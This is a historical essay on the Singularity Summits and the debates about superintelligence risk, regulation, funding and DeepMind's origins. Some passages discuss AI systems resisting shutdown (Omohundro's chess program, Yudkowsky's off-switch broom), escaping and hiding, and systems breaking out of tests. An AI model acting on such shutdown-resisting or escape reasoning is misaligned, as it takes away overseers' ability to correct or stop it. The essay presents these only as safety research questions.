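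Robin Hanson was less troubled by changing values. In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, he argued that such conflicts over values are common between generations. The ancient Greeks would have disliked much of what their descendants did, even though no machines were involved. This is a fair reason not to treat every change in values as a disaster. But the Greeks' descendants had human brains and still loved their children and feared pain, whereas a machine's values might not stay within such narrow limits.

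### The open problems of 2011

By 2011 Yudkowsky was presenting Friendly AI as a list of unsolved problems in mathematics. His talk that year was called "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence", and readers quoted several of the problems when they discussed it under *Official Videos from the Singularity Summit*. Each quoted problem concerns something a designer would need to know before trusting a machine.

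**Working out what a person wants.** Yudkowsky asked how to derive a utility function from a realistic model of how a human makes decisions. A smoker might buy a packet every day and swear every January to give up. An accurate model of his brain would predict both the purchases and the promises, but wouldn't show which of them expresses his real preference. A commenter replied that economists already had a theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. An economist applying it to the smoker would probably conclude that he wants cigarettes, and a helpful machine would then bring him more. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky also treated building software that does what people mean as a major technical challenge.

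*So You Want to Save the World*, an overview by Luke Muehlhauser, explains the need for a "reflective" decision theory, one that an agent can apply to radical changes in itself. Suppose an AI designs a successor that acts only when it can prove an action safe. Before switching it on, the AI tries to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor reasons by the same rules, Löb's theorem prevents this, because a consistent system of ordinary mathematics can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable. A system that could do so could prove anything, including falsehoods. The AI could accept a successor that reasons by weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

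An agent with limited time has to act before it has finished its calculations. For example, an AI that has an hour to decide whether a million lines of code contain a fatal error needs sensible odds on a fact that it could work out with enough time. Ordinary probability theory deals well with coin tosses but badly with questions like whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7, because the answer follows from the definition of pi and a perfect reasoner would be certain of it. Researchers at MIRI published a substantial partial solution to this problem in 2016.

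**Counting copies.** Yudkowsky asked why even ideal reasoners seemed to need extra assumptions about their own place in the world. One such ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that prefers short programs, as Legg's measure of intelligence does. For example, someone might toss a fair coin and wake one copy of an AI if it lands heads, or 1,000 copies if it lands tails. A copy that wakes might put the chance of tails at one half, because the coin is fair, or at 1,000 in 1,001, because nearly all the copies that could be waking are in the tails case. People rarely face this question, but an AI might, because software is easy to copy.

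If two identical calculators in different cities work out 17 × 23, neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 391 on one screen knows what is on the other. A theory that considers only causes misses this logical connection, which matters when an AI plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Say each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. An AI that treats the copy's choice as already settled will always find that it gains by defecting, so both defect and get $1. If it takes into account that the copy must reach the same answer, it cooperates and gets $3. The commenter thought an ordinary maximiser would cooperate anyway, but that depends on how it calculates the effects of its choice, which Yudkowsky wanted to make precise.

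He returned to these subjects in a 2016 lecture for Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, the host of the first summit, and added a problem that bears more directly on control. MIRI's *AI Alignment* contains the transcript. His example was the enchanted broom from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, whose task is to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and its owner adds an off switch. Like Omohundro's chess program, the broom has a reason to resist being stopped. If the owner also gives it 1 for being off, it may try to get itself switched off, which is less work than carrying water. The owner can balance the two scores exactly, so that the broom has no preference between staying on and being switched off. But then it has no reason to keep the switch working, or to put one on any broom it builds.

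AGI builders thought Yudkowsky was asking for too much. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that no method was likely to guarantee friendliness, but that people could still improve the odds. Yudkowsky had already told Shane Legg, in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," which was why he didn't expect to add safety to an otherwise finished machine.

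Goertzel and Pitt were probably right to doubt that anyone can guarantee a superintelligence will be friendly to people. A proof about a program holds only if its assumptions about the world are true, and nobody can prove those. But developers who try to improve the odds need to tell whether they have succeeded, and for that they have to rely on how the machine behaves in tests.

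## Should the work be stopped, regulated or hurried?

Few speakers at the summits recommended not building a superintelligence, although that is the obvious precaution if nobody can be sure one is safe before it runs. Some wanted governments to control the work, and the Singularity Institute wanted to build a safe machine before anyone else built a dangerous one. Peter Thiel worried most that the work would take too long.

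### McKibben, Joy and relinquishment

Bill McKibben gave a talk called "Being good enough" at the first summit. MIRI lists a recording but no transcript. According to Hibbard, McKibben wanted "a total prohibition" of the radical new technologies.

McKibben had given his reasons in his 2003 book *Enough*. He argued that people already have what they need for a good life, and that re-engineering their minds and bodies would remove the effort and limits that give it meaning. For example, a marathon runner whose parents had chosen his genes for endurance couldn't tell how much of the race was his own achievement. This objection applies even if nothing goes wrong and the superintelligence is perfectly kind.

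His examples of people who had rejected a technology included the Amish and the Japanese, who largely gave up guns in the seventeenth century. Neither is very encouraging. The Amish restrain only themselves, in a country that doesn't share their rules. Japan's rulers kept guns scarce for two centuries, but they ran a closed and authoritarian state, and its isolation ended after American warships arrived in 1853.

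Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had made the better-known call for relinquishment in a 2000 Wired essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He worried that an engineered virus or a self-replicating robot could multiply and might be made by a small group with the right knowledge, unlike a nuclear bomb, which explodes once and takes a state to build. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, and he wanted inspections to check that everyone complied.

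Joy wrote the essay after meeting Kurzweil, who was still answering it at the 2009 summit. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Kurzweil said that giving up the technologies would deprive people of great benefits, that only totalitarian governments could enforce it, and that it would drive the technologies underground.

A ban would mean losing real benefits, and the longer it lasted, the greater the loss. About 55 million people died in 2009, or roughly 0.8 percent of the 6.8 billion alive. Suppose, very generously, that a good superintelligence would have saved them all. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance that the machine kills everyone by more than 0.8 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. Kurzweil's point is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a pause used to make the machine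 safer.

Kurzweil's claim that a ban would need totalitarian enforcement is too sweeping. Many democracies forbid human cloning without having become police states. The surveillance a ban needs depends on what inspectors have to find. Uranium enrichment is easier to detect than many activities because it takes a factory. If anyone could write an AGI on a home computer, a government would have to watch every home computer, and Kurzweil would be right. But *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) had predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. That prediction has held up well. A limit on building the largest systems is therefore easier to enforce than Kurzweil assumed, though it is harder to stop people copying a finished system, which takes only a disk.

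Some work would certainly continue in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. But secret laboratories have to hide their purchases and can't hire openly, so even a ban that some people evaded might slow the work. Kurzweil's warnings about tyranny and secrecy are also in tension, because the more completely a government enforces a ban, the less research escapes it.

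Kurzweil said that both warnings were the message of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Schulman, in the live coverage, suggested that Kurzweil reread it. The novel partly supports Kurzweil on tyranny, because Huxley's World State suppresses research that might upset its stability, but it has no underground laboratories.

Hibbard had a more practical objection to McKibben: nobody could persuade every government to agree. He also thought it would be shameful to forbid technologies that could give everyone a much better life. He suggested that people decide which values they want to preserve, then look for ways to have the benefits without losing those values. That requires somebody to set and enforce conditions on the work.

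### Licences, treaties and a social wage

Charles Harper gave the most general reason for public control in 2007. He argued that cultures do not easily create "parallel capacities of stewardship" to match what science makes possible, a problem he called the "dilemma of power". Bailey thought that falling rates of violence refuted this, but he also said that 262 million people died by violence in the twentieth century, mostly at the hands of governments with fairly crude technology, which supports Harper's argument. A falling average is also poor evidence about the worst case. A person's risk of being murdered can fall over decades while the number of people a single order could kill rises from thousands to hundreds of millions.

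James Hughes told the same meeting that he wanted futurists to "come in from the cold" and influence ordinary public policy. He agreed with the Singularity Institute that AGI was likely and dangerous, but distrusted the hope that "three guys in their shorts" in a computer laboratory would solve all the world's problems. He said that a person who walks around certain that nuclear war is coming has fallen into apocalyptic thinking, while a person who works on arms control and diplomacy is taking the danger seriously.

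Hughes wanted controls to become stricter as the danger increased. He argued that because people need a licence to drive a car, a mind that wants equally dangerous powers should need one too. He suggested that the most powerful superintelligences, like nuclear weapons, might belong only to governments. Some technologies might need a ban, he thought, because it might not always be "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

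Hughes pointed out that some of the means of regulating AI already existed. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, about 40 countries restricted trade in supercomputers and cryptographic software. The networks that dealt with computer viruses could also watch for self-willed programs. The Human Genome Project had set aside 5 percent of its funding to study ethical, legal and social questions, and an international AI programme could do the same. Hughes thought machines would probably take over most jobs by the middle of the century, so he also wanted rich countries to pay everyone a "social wage" out of what the robots produced. He would give machine minds the right to own property and vote if they could understand and obey the duties of a citizen.

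Hughes cited the Storm worm as evidence that the problem had already begun. Bailey's figure of more than 50 million infected computers seems to be a slip. In the transcript, Hughes says the worm infected up to two million machines and that 56 million infected messages crossed the internet on the worst day. The smaller figure doesn't weaken his point that the program defended itself, and IBM's security director had never seen an automated response like it.

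Hughes also argued against relying on Friendly AI because motives can drift. One of his slides showed a robot swearing on Wikipedia's entry for "honor" not to kill anyone, then editing the entry. Omohundro would have answered that a rational machine protects its goals from change. But a machine with messier motives might not, and then outside control would matter more.

Bailey objected to government ownership on the grounds that governments can themselves be "not-so-smart superhuman psychopaths." Hughes had partly anticipated this by specifying accountable, democratic government, but many governments that could afford a superintelligence are neither. Hughes also acknowledged that a police force that hunts rogue AIs would need AIs of its own, and that its officers might control them only about as well as a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield. He proposed enhancing the officers, which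 would work only if enhancement kept pace with the machines.

### Hibbard against the institute

Hibbard argued for regulation because of who would own the machines. Individual researchers might have the crucial ideas, and many would want to help humanity, but corporations and governments would pay for the computers and would build AIs that valued profit or power. Car makers and chemical companies behave better because the law forces them to, and he thought AI companies would need to be regulated too. He wanted a broad public movement like the environmental one, and a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

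The institute's founding text on Friendly AI took the opposite view. In a passage Hibbard quoted, it predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also argued that regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were most likely to be able to make an AI friendly. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

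Hibbard had the stronger argument in this exchange, because a bright researcher who could solve a problem may not get the time or permission to do so if an employer wants the product soon. But the institute had a point about Congress. Elsewhere in the same critique, Hibbard complained that the institute had no rigorous standard for words like "good" and "mistaken", and a regulator would need one just as much. The institute's request that he draft an enforceable regulation was fair, and he drafted one.

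Hibbard went further and accused the institute of contempt for ordinary people. Its attitude reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity. His later paper, *Open Source AI*, called the institute's political position "puzzling". If AI needs strict constraints to avoid a disaster, who but governments will enforce them? And why would people who despised public opinion hold a yearly public conference?

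The second question is easy to answer, because the institute wanted donors and researchers, not votes. His first is much harder. Hibbard suspected that the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react, which he thought very unlikely to work. He expected years or even decades to pass between the first human-level AI and an intelligence explosion, because a mind has to learn from experience, and in that time democratic governments could outspend everyone else. Much of the disagreement about regulation was therefore about speed, since an explosion that took a weekend would leave his agency no time to hold a hearing.

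### What Salamon's sum was worth

The institute believed that nobody could steer an intelligence explosion once it had started, so the research had to come first. Reason reported that Salamon called creating a friendly superintelligence the "hardest goal humans have ever tried". In her opening talk, she listed some places to begin, including moral psychology, theoretical computer science and the study of how people make decisions. She returned at the end of the summit with a rough calculation of how much such research was worth.

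She began with a complaint about the way people make choices. They will spend four years in medical school because they like the idea of being a doctor, without first comparing salaries. Writing down even a bad estimate, she argued, helps people see which questions deserve more thought. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post that her talk inspired, lists her inputs:

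- an 80 percent chance that somebody builds AI before humanity dies out in some other way
- an 80 percent chance that an AI without safeguards would kill us
- a 40 percent chance that people manage to create safeguards
- a 30 percent chance that current work is what saves us

These multiply to 7.7 percent, which the post gives as 7. With about seven billion people alive, that is an expected 540 million lives. Salamon then divided the total by the effort required and got about 800 lives for every half day of work, and about 800 for every $100, according to a reader who quoted her transcript under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011).

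The size of the effort follows from these figures. At eight lives per dollar, 540 million lives cost $67 million. If half a day of a researcher's work costs $100, a year costs about $50,000, so the money would pay for some 1,300 years of one person's work.

The New Atlantis (2009) mistakenly reported the 7 percent as the risk from AI, and guessed that it meant the chance of the world ending. On her figures, it was the chance that current research would prevent an AI from killing everyone. The chance that an AI would kill everyone if nobody created safeguards was 80 percent of 80 percent, or 64 percent.

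Her least certain input was probably the last one, because in 2009 the research had hardly begun. This is what happens to the answer if that number changes and everything else, including the $67 million, stays the same:

| Chance that current work saves us | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent (Salamon) | 538 million | 12.5 cents |
| 1 percent | 18 million | $3.75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 179,000 | $375 |
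| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,800 | $37,500 |

Estimates for good health charities around that time ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $1,600 per life saved. The research would cost less than $1,600 per expected life saved if its chance of being decisive were better than about 1 in 43,000. Nobody can tell whether it meets that threshold, because there is no way to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million when the event has never happened.

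Readers of the forum post objected mainly that Salamon had made the numbers up. One called the 80 percent chance that AI will kill us "entirely devoid of content". Under the fundraising appeal, another reader argued that a rough calculation with such a spectacular answer is probably wrong. He was right to be suspicious, because if nearly all charities need hundreds of dollars to save a life, a claim to do it for 12.5 cents is much more likely to be mistaken than true.

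Salamon's probabilities were not tiny, but her conclusion tempts people to say that even a tiny probability would be enough to support it. The problem with that reasoning is clearest when future generations count. Suppose that ten million billion people could live in the future if humanity survives. One chance in a trillion of saving them is then worth 10,000 lives. A rival fundraiser can claim a larger benefit by imagining ten times as many people, and no evidence could show that his chance of success is ten times smaller. Since the stakes have no upper limit, donors who reason this way will give to whoever describes the largest ones.

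Small probabilities also leave little room for mistakes about harm. If a project has a 1 percent chance of preventing extinction and a 0.8 percent chance of causing it, the net gain is only 0.2 percentage points, and a slight error in either number could mean the project does more harm than good. The risk was plausible here, since persuading clever people that AI matters may inspire some of them to build it carelessly.

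The forum post described another way the research could backfire. It gave a 20 percent chance to a world in which intelligence is conceptually clean, so that designers can prove things about it, and a 60 percent chance to one in which intelligence is messy and depends on trial and error. If the institute studied only clean designs and discouraged work on messy ones, it might leave people less prepared for the more likely world. The neural networks of 2026 are much closer to the messy kind.

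Salamon warned the audience not to trust her calculation too much, then weakened the warning by saying that the bargain seemed robust. She later withdrew that claim and said that her estimate had fallen, though it was still high. The calculation was a good reason to examine the problem more closely, but it was worth very little as an estimate of the price per life.

A newer calculation by Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't rely on future generations or a tiny probability. It starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified. This assumes that the spending works. If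 it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would support about a tenth of the money.

### Yudkowsky on giant risks

In his 2009 talk, "Cognitive biases and giant risks", Yudkowsky blamed the way people think for the fact that almost nobody was working on a problem he considered so serious. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), his earlier chapter on the subject, starts from the observation that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. Even a greedy company needs the world to survive in order to make a profit, so mistakes are more likely than malice to cause a catastrophe.

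According to The New Atlantis, Yudkowsky told the audience that people overestimate how many deaths murder causes relative to stomach cancer, because murder is more frightening. He said extinction is even harder to judge because nobody remembers one, the numbers are too large to feel, and future technology is difficult to imagine. People also check whether others are worried, as bystanders do in an emergency, and if everyone waits for someone else, nobody acts. He asked why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence, and answered that we are crazy.

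Another of his examples, the conjunction fallacy, can also be used against his own side. People tend to find a more detailed story more likely, although each added detail can only make it less likely. A forecast in which an AI escapes, hides, builds nanotechnology and kills everyone is more vivid than "something goes badly wrong", but less probable. The same applies to Kurzweil's detailed accounts of a happy future. A list of biases is a good reason to check an estimate of risk, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too low or too high.

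Schulman objected that people who spent everything on avoiding extinction would lose sight of what they live for. But so little money went to existential threats that Yudkowsky could double it without anyone giving up the things they live for. Schulman's better objection was that people disagree about which threats are existential, and that politics exists to settle such disagreements. Hibbard had said much the same to the institute six years earlier.

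Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* drew the opposite lesson from both talks. It argued that such foolish human decisions are an excellent reason to build AI as fast as possible and let it make some decisions instead. According to the post, a machine wouldn't need superintelligence to do better, because people are "a low bar". The post also criticized Salamon for leaving the welfare of AIs out of her calculation, although future machines might deserve as much moral concern as people.

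Counting the machines' welfare could change the total, but it supports hurrying only if machines built in a hurry would have good lives. Omohundro's chess program shows the problem with the claim about better decisions. It makes excellent decisions, but its goal is to win more games, and people who hand their choices to a better reasoner still need its goals to match their own.

### Thiel's fear of delay

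Thiel's show of hands had revealed a fear that the singularity would come late. He shared that fear and made an economic case for speed. He said that all credit is a claim on the future. A lender expects the borrower to have more money later, and in a growing economy this usually works out. When growth falls short, people can't meet the claims, and there is a crash. The New Atlantis reported that he therefore thought the previous year's financial crisis was really a crisis of technology. Khan came away from the talk with the same argument, that economists' projections assume new technology will keep raising productivity.

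Thiel predicted that without fast growth Americans might have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80. A simple example shows how such numbers can arise. A man earns the same salary from 25 to 65 and wants 80 percent of it every year until he dies at 85. If his savings earn 5 percent a year after inflation, he has to save about 8 percent of his salary. If they earn nothing after inflation, he has to save 40 percent, because 40 years of saving must pay for 20 years of retirement. He could instead work until 80 and save about 7 percent. Either change would be enough in this example, so Thiel's forecast of both was unusually gloomy.

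Some of his evidence was doubtful. He said that real wages had not risen since 1973 and that Americans worked many more hours a year. A reader of the live coverage replied that pay had risen once benefits such as health insurance were included, and that average hours had fallen from 1,888 in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008.

Schulman queued to ask what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel answered that there might be another collapse, and that people would have to deal with it then. Schulman compared Thiel's argument to claiming that a pair of threes should beat a flush because he had already spent the winnings on next month's rent. The joke is a little unfair, since Thiel was saying how much people who had bet on growth would lose if it didn't come, not that it must come because they had bet on it.

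The bigger weakness in Thiel's argument is that needing growth is different from needing a singularity. Ordinary innovation could pay for pensions if it sped up a little. Having to save 40 percent of their incomes would be unpleasant for people, but a country could recover from that, and it couldn't recover from a machine that killed everybody. Thiel asked for a "good singularity", so his argument supports haste only if haste doesn't make a bad one more likely. He seems to have understood this, because he was also funding the institute's research.

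Another reader made a stronger case for speed, arguing that a giant meteor or a pandemic could arrive while people waited, and that a superintelligence might deal with either easily. The danger from meteors is very small. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen perhaps once in 100 million years, so waiting 30 years would add a risk of about 1 in 3 million. Pandemics are a more serious worry, but vaccines and better surveillance don't require a superintelligence.

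### Vinge: it depends who moves first

In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, given at the last summit, Vinge (2012) asked which of four kinds of greater intelligence would arrive first. One was ordinary AI, and another was intelligence amplification, in which computers supply the processing power and people do "what we've always been best at, and that is wanting things". A third, "digital gaia", was a world in which almost every object contains a small networked processor. This frightened him the most because he expected it to be about as stable as the financial markets. The fourth was the internet together with the hundreds of millions of people who use it.

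Vinge hoped for the fourth and thought it had a good chance. Players of an online protein-folding game, some without any training in biology, had outdone molecular biologists. Volunteers had taken 100 hours to finish an analysis that its organisers had expected to take a year. Vinge said that in the history of life, first movers had done terrible things to their potential competitors, but that a first mover made of people would be "profoundly human". He said it wouldn't wipe out machines because it couldn't resist tinkering with them, and it would be well placed to guide the other kinds of intelligence safely.

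A man in the audience asked how the crowd would do this. Vinge admitted that he was tempted not to answer, and said that people needed something as clever as the group mind to work it out. His answer left the plan without a mechanism. People arguing about dangerous technology lack the shared goal and the running score that protein folders have.

Still, his question is better than asking whether to go faster or slower, because it lets people hurry the tools that help them think and hold back the machines that might replace them. But the two are hard to separate. What the crowd wrote on the internet became training material for language models, which helped ordinary AI advance.

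The fear of a bad first mover is also behind the 2026 calls to slow down. That September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. NDTV reported that month that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

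Many of these concerns had been raised before. Harper had worried that power was growing faster than stewardship, Hibbard had wanted outsiders to see what the builders were doing, and Hughes had wanted treaties. But in 2007 the people asking for restraint were mostly a foundation executive, a sociologist and a few other outsiders, while the AGI builders on the programme asked for money. In 2026 some of the most prominent builders are also asking for restraint, about systems that they already sell and that have broken out of tests. They want to set a pace for the technology, whereas Joy wanted to relinquish it. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since no company can coordinate an industry or sign a treaty by itself.

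## What did the summits change?

AI company heads in 2026 repeated warnings that speakers had given at the summits. Those speakers also wrote blogs, published papers and met donors privately, and much of what followed might therefore have happened without the conference.

### Tickets and donations

The best evidence about money comes from the institute's tax filings. A prospective donor worked through those for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI* (2011), an analysis on Less Wrong, the discussion forum the institute had founded. The 2007 summit cost $101,577. If ticket income was about $50,000, as the commenter under Yudkowsky's notice had said, the audience paid for roughly half of it. (The analyst wrote that the summit was free until 2008, but he also noted that it first brought in income in 2007, when a ticket cost $50.)

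Costs rose every year after that, and income from tickets and sponsors kept up. If all of the about 900 people at the 2009 meeting had paid the full $498, tickets would have brought in nearly $450,000. Speakers and reporters presumably paid nothing, so the real figure was lower. The analyst reported that the summit made a surplus in 2010, although he did not yet have that year's tax filing.

*Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (Louie, 2011) listed the next summit first among the plans that donors could support. A reader objected that the summit usually broke even or made a little money, so his donation would make no difference to it. He was probably right. By then the summit could pay for itself, but there is no sign that it earned enough to pay for much research.

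The summits' effect on donations to the Singularity Institute is hard to measure. Donations grew steadily from 2006, the year of the first summit, but the institute also expanded its fundraising that year, and a few people gave most of the money. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Thiel's hedge fund co-sponsored the first summit, so the summit can't have introduced him to the institute.

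The institute later asked its larger donors how they had found it. According to the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), about 35 people who had each given more than $3,000 in 2013 replied. Twenty-one had first found the institute through Yudkowsky's posts on Less Wrong or an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias, and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction in which he taught readers to reason better. That leaves about ten for all other routes, including the summits.

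The survey may understate the summits' effect on donations. It left out anyone who had stopped giving by 2013, and a person who first read a blog might have decided to donate after hearing a talk. But MIRI thought that some supporters had donated less, or not at all, because they had bought a summit ticket.

Donations grew by about 75 percent, to roughly $1.6 million, in the first fundraising year after the summits ended. Most of the increase came from a $525,000 gift of cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb. Without it, donations would still have grown, but by less than 20 percent.

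By the end of 2013 MIRI doubted that it gained much by appealing directly to the public about superintelligence. The outreach section of MIRI's *2013 in Review* says that Yudkowsky's appeals in the institute's early years, before he wrote his essays on reasoning, reached people selected for "interest in future technology" rather than for reasoning well. It says that their replies to his basic arguments about superintelligence resembled free association, and that readers who came to him to improve their reasoning were more likely to do something useful afterwards. The review does not say this about the summits' audiences, but the donor survey suggests that his writing brought in more large donors than the summits did.

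### What Tallinn told Karnofsky

The donor Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has said in interviews that he became interested by reading Yudkowsky's essays and then arranged to meet him in 2009. He was already convinced when he spoke at the last two summits, so his support should not be credited to them.

In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute's value with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They continued by email until late June and published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that pointing it out was by far its most important contribution. He also valued the summit as "a venue for discussing and disseminating these ideas". But he thought tools for making AI safer were clearly worth more than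 awareness, and that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was already doing.

Karnofsky doubted that the institute's research would ever matter. He expected the first AGI to resemble Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. An AGI could predict the results of many possible actions and report the best one, and a person would decide whether to take it. The institute was studying machines that rewrite themselves and act on their own, so if he was right, its work would have little to do with the machines people built.

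Tallinn replied that it would be easy to turn such an adviser into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asked it for the best next step and carried out the answer. Competing groups would be under pressure to do this, because waiting for a person to act on the advice would waste time. He summarised Karnofsky's position as requiring that the first AGI would be an adviser, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make a different kind of AGI. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Tallinn put the probability below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent.

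Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his view. He thought it more likely that people working with narrow AI would overtake the institute's research before anyone built an AGI, an argument that Tallinn's multiplication doesn't affect.

Dario Amodei, then a young scientist, also took part in the phone call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said that there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they expected, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. He found the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply to what happened.

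Fifteen years later, both sides can claim some success. Language models began by answering questions, much as Karnofsky expected. Developers then connected them to other software and ran them in loops, as Tallinn expected. Karnofsky had thought people would wait until they were very confident that this was safe, but developers did not. These systems are trained neural networks, however, and the institute's mathematics of self-rewriting programs has had little influence on how companies build them. MIRI turned from technical research towards policy in 2023.

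The later careers of the three men show how little one can infer from a person's early opinion of the institute. Karnofsky advised against donating to it in 2012, but Open Philanthropy, the foundation he later led, had given it almost $15 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first big investment round in 2021. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists Thiel's foundation and Tallinn among the ten donors who have each given MIRI at least $500,000. These gifts and investments can't simply be credited to the summits.

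### A minute with Thiel

The evidence that the summits helped DeepMind is much stronger. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the August 2010 summit, shortly before they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman, and they came partly to meet Thiel. Hassabis has said that they spent about a year planning how to approach him and expected to have only a minute of his attention.

Hassabis had been a strong chess player in his youth and knew that Thiel had been one too. When they met at a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about chess and didn't mention his company. He suggested that the game works so well because a bishop and a knight are worth about the same but have very different powers. Thiel was intrigued and invited Hassabis back the next day to pitch the company. Cade Metz tells this story in his history *Genius Makers* (2021) and puts Thiel's investment at £1.4 million, about $2.25 million.

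DeepMind's founders might have found the money without the summit. Legg already knew people around the institute. He had worked for Goertzel in New York and had won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch for his doctoral research. Thiel was one of the institute's largest donors, so Legg could probably have been introduced to him without giving a talk. DeepMind also had other early investors, including Tallinn and Elon Musk.

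But a company's first investor is harder to find than later ones, and few people in 2010 would have backed a company that promised to build a general intelligence, had no product and wanted to stay in London. Legg later said they had needed somebody contrarian, because any professor the investor consulted would have advised against it. DeepMind would probably have found backing eventually, but the summit brought its founders to one of the few people likely to provide it.

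The consequences went beyond DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly for £400 million. Musk has said that he helped to found OpenAI the following year partly because he feared Google would control advanced AI. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind to get funded. Altman may have been teasing him, but the claim has some basis, because a conference that the institute ran out of fear of superintelligence did help to finance DeepMind, whose purpose was to build AGI.

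This wasn't necessarily a failure by the institute's own standards. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", so at least one of DeepMind's founders shared the institute's fears. Helping the worried founders may have been sensible if somebody less concerned would otherwise have built the same systems a few years later. But if nobody else would have built them for a decade, the summit reduced the time that safety researchers needed.

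Other possible effects of the summits are hard to prove. MIRI lists both Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark among the 2011 speakers, and three years later they and others founded the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI safety. Chris Olah, who appeared in 2012 with other young people whom Thiel had paid to skip university, later became a leading researcher on how neural networks work inside and a co-founder of Anthropic. But a programme shows only that people attended the same event. Olah was on stage because of Thiel's fellowship, and he might well have had the same career if he had not attended.

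### From the stage into print

Several arguments from the summits later appeared in a form that other researchers could cite. Such arguments last longer than a talk, which reaches a few hundred people, most of whom forget it.

In March 2008, six months after his summit talk, Omohundro presented a shorter and clearer version at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, as a paper called *The Basic AI Drives*. Bostrom built on it in a 2012 paper and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea to a much larger public. The summit gave Omohundro an early audience, but his argument would almost certainly have spread without it, because he had another conference where he could present it and Bostrom read papers on the subject as part of his job. Chalmers's paper is better evidence of the summit's influence, since he credited the invitation with making him think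 further about the subject.

Salamon's four claims appeared, condensed to three, in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter she wrote with Muehlhauser for the academic volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. Springer published the volume electronically in 2012 and in hardback in April 2013. The chapter argues that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it comes, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow. It also argues that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit people enormously.

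In 2009 Salamon said on stage that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *would* kill us. In print, she and Muehlhauser said more carefully that it *could* destroy what we value. The printed claim is harder to refute, because a critic would have to show that no such explosion could be disastrous, rather than describe one that people survive.

The volume also printed short replies from critics after many of the chapters, an exchange that had been rare at the summits. Contributors included Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Koene, Arel and Bray, who again argued that a brain is not a machine. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether hopes of immortality in software were science or faith. The editors had put out their own call for papers rather than publishing the summits' proceedings, but many contributors had first presented their arguments at a summit.

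The editors included a report by people who were dismissive of the singularity. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers to consider where their field was going. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on rules for research that moves genes between organisms. Six months later Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim summary, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

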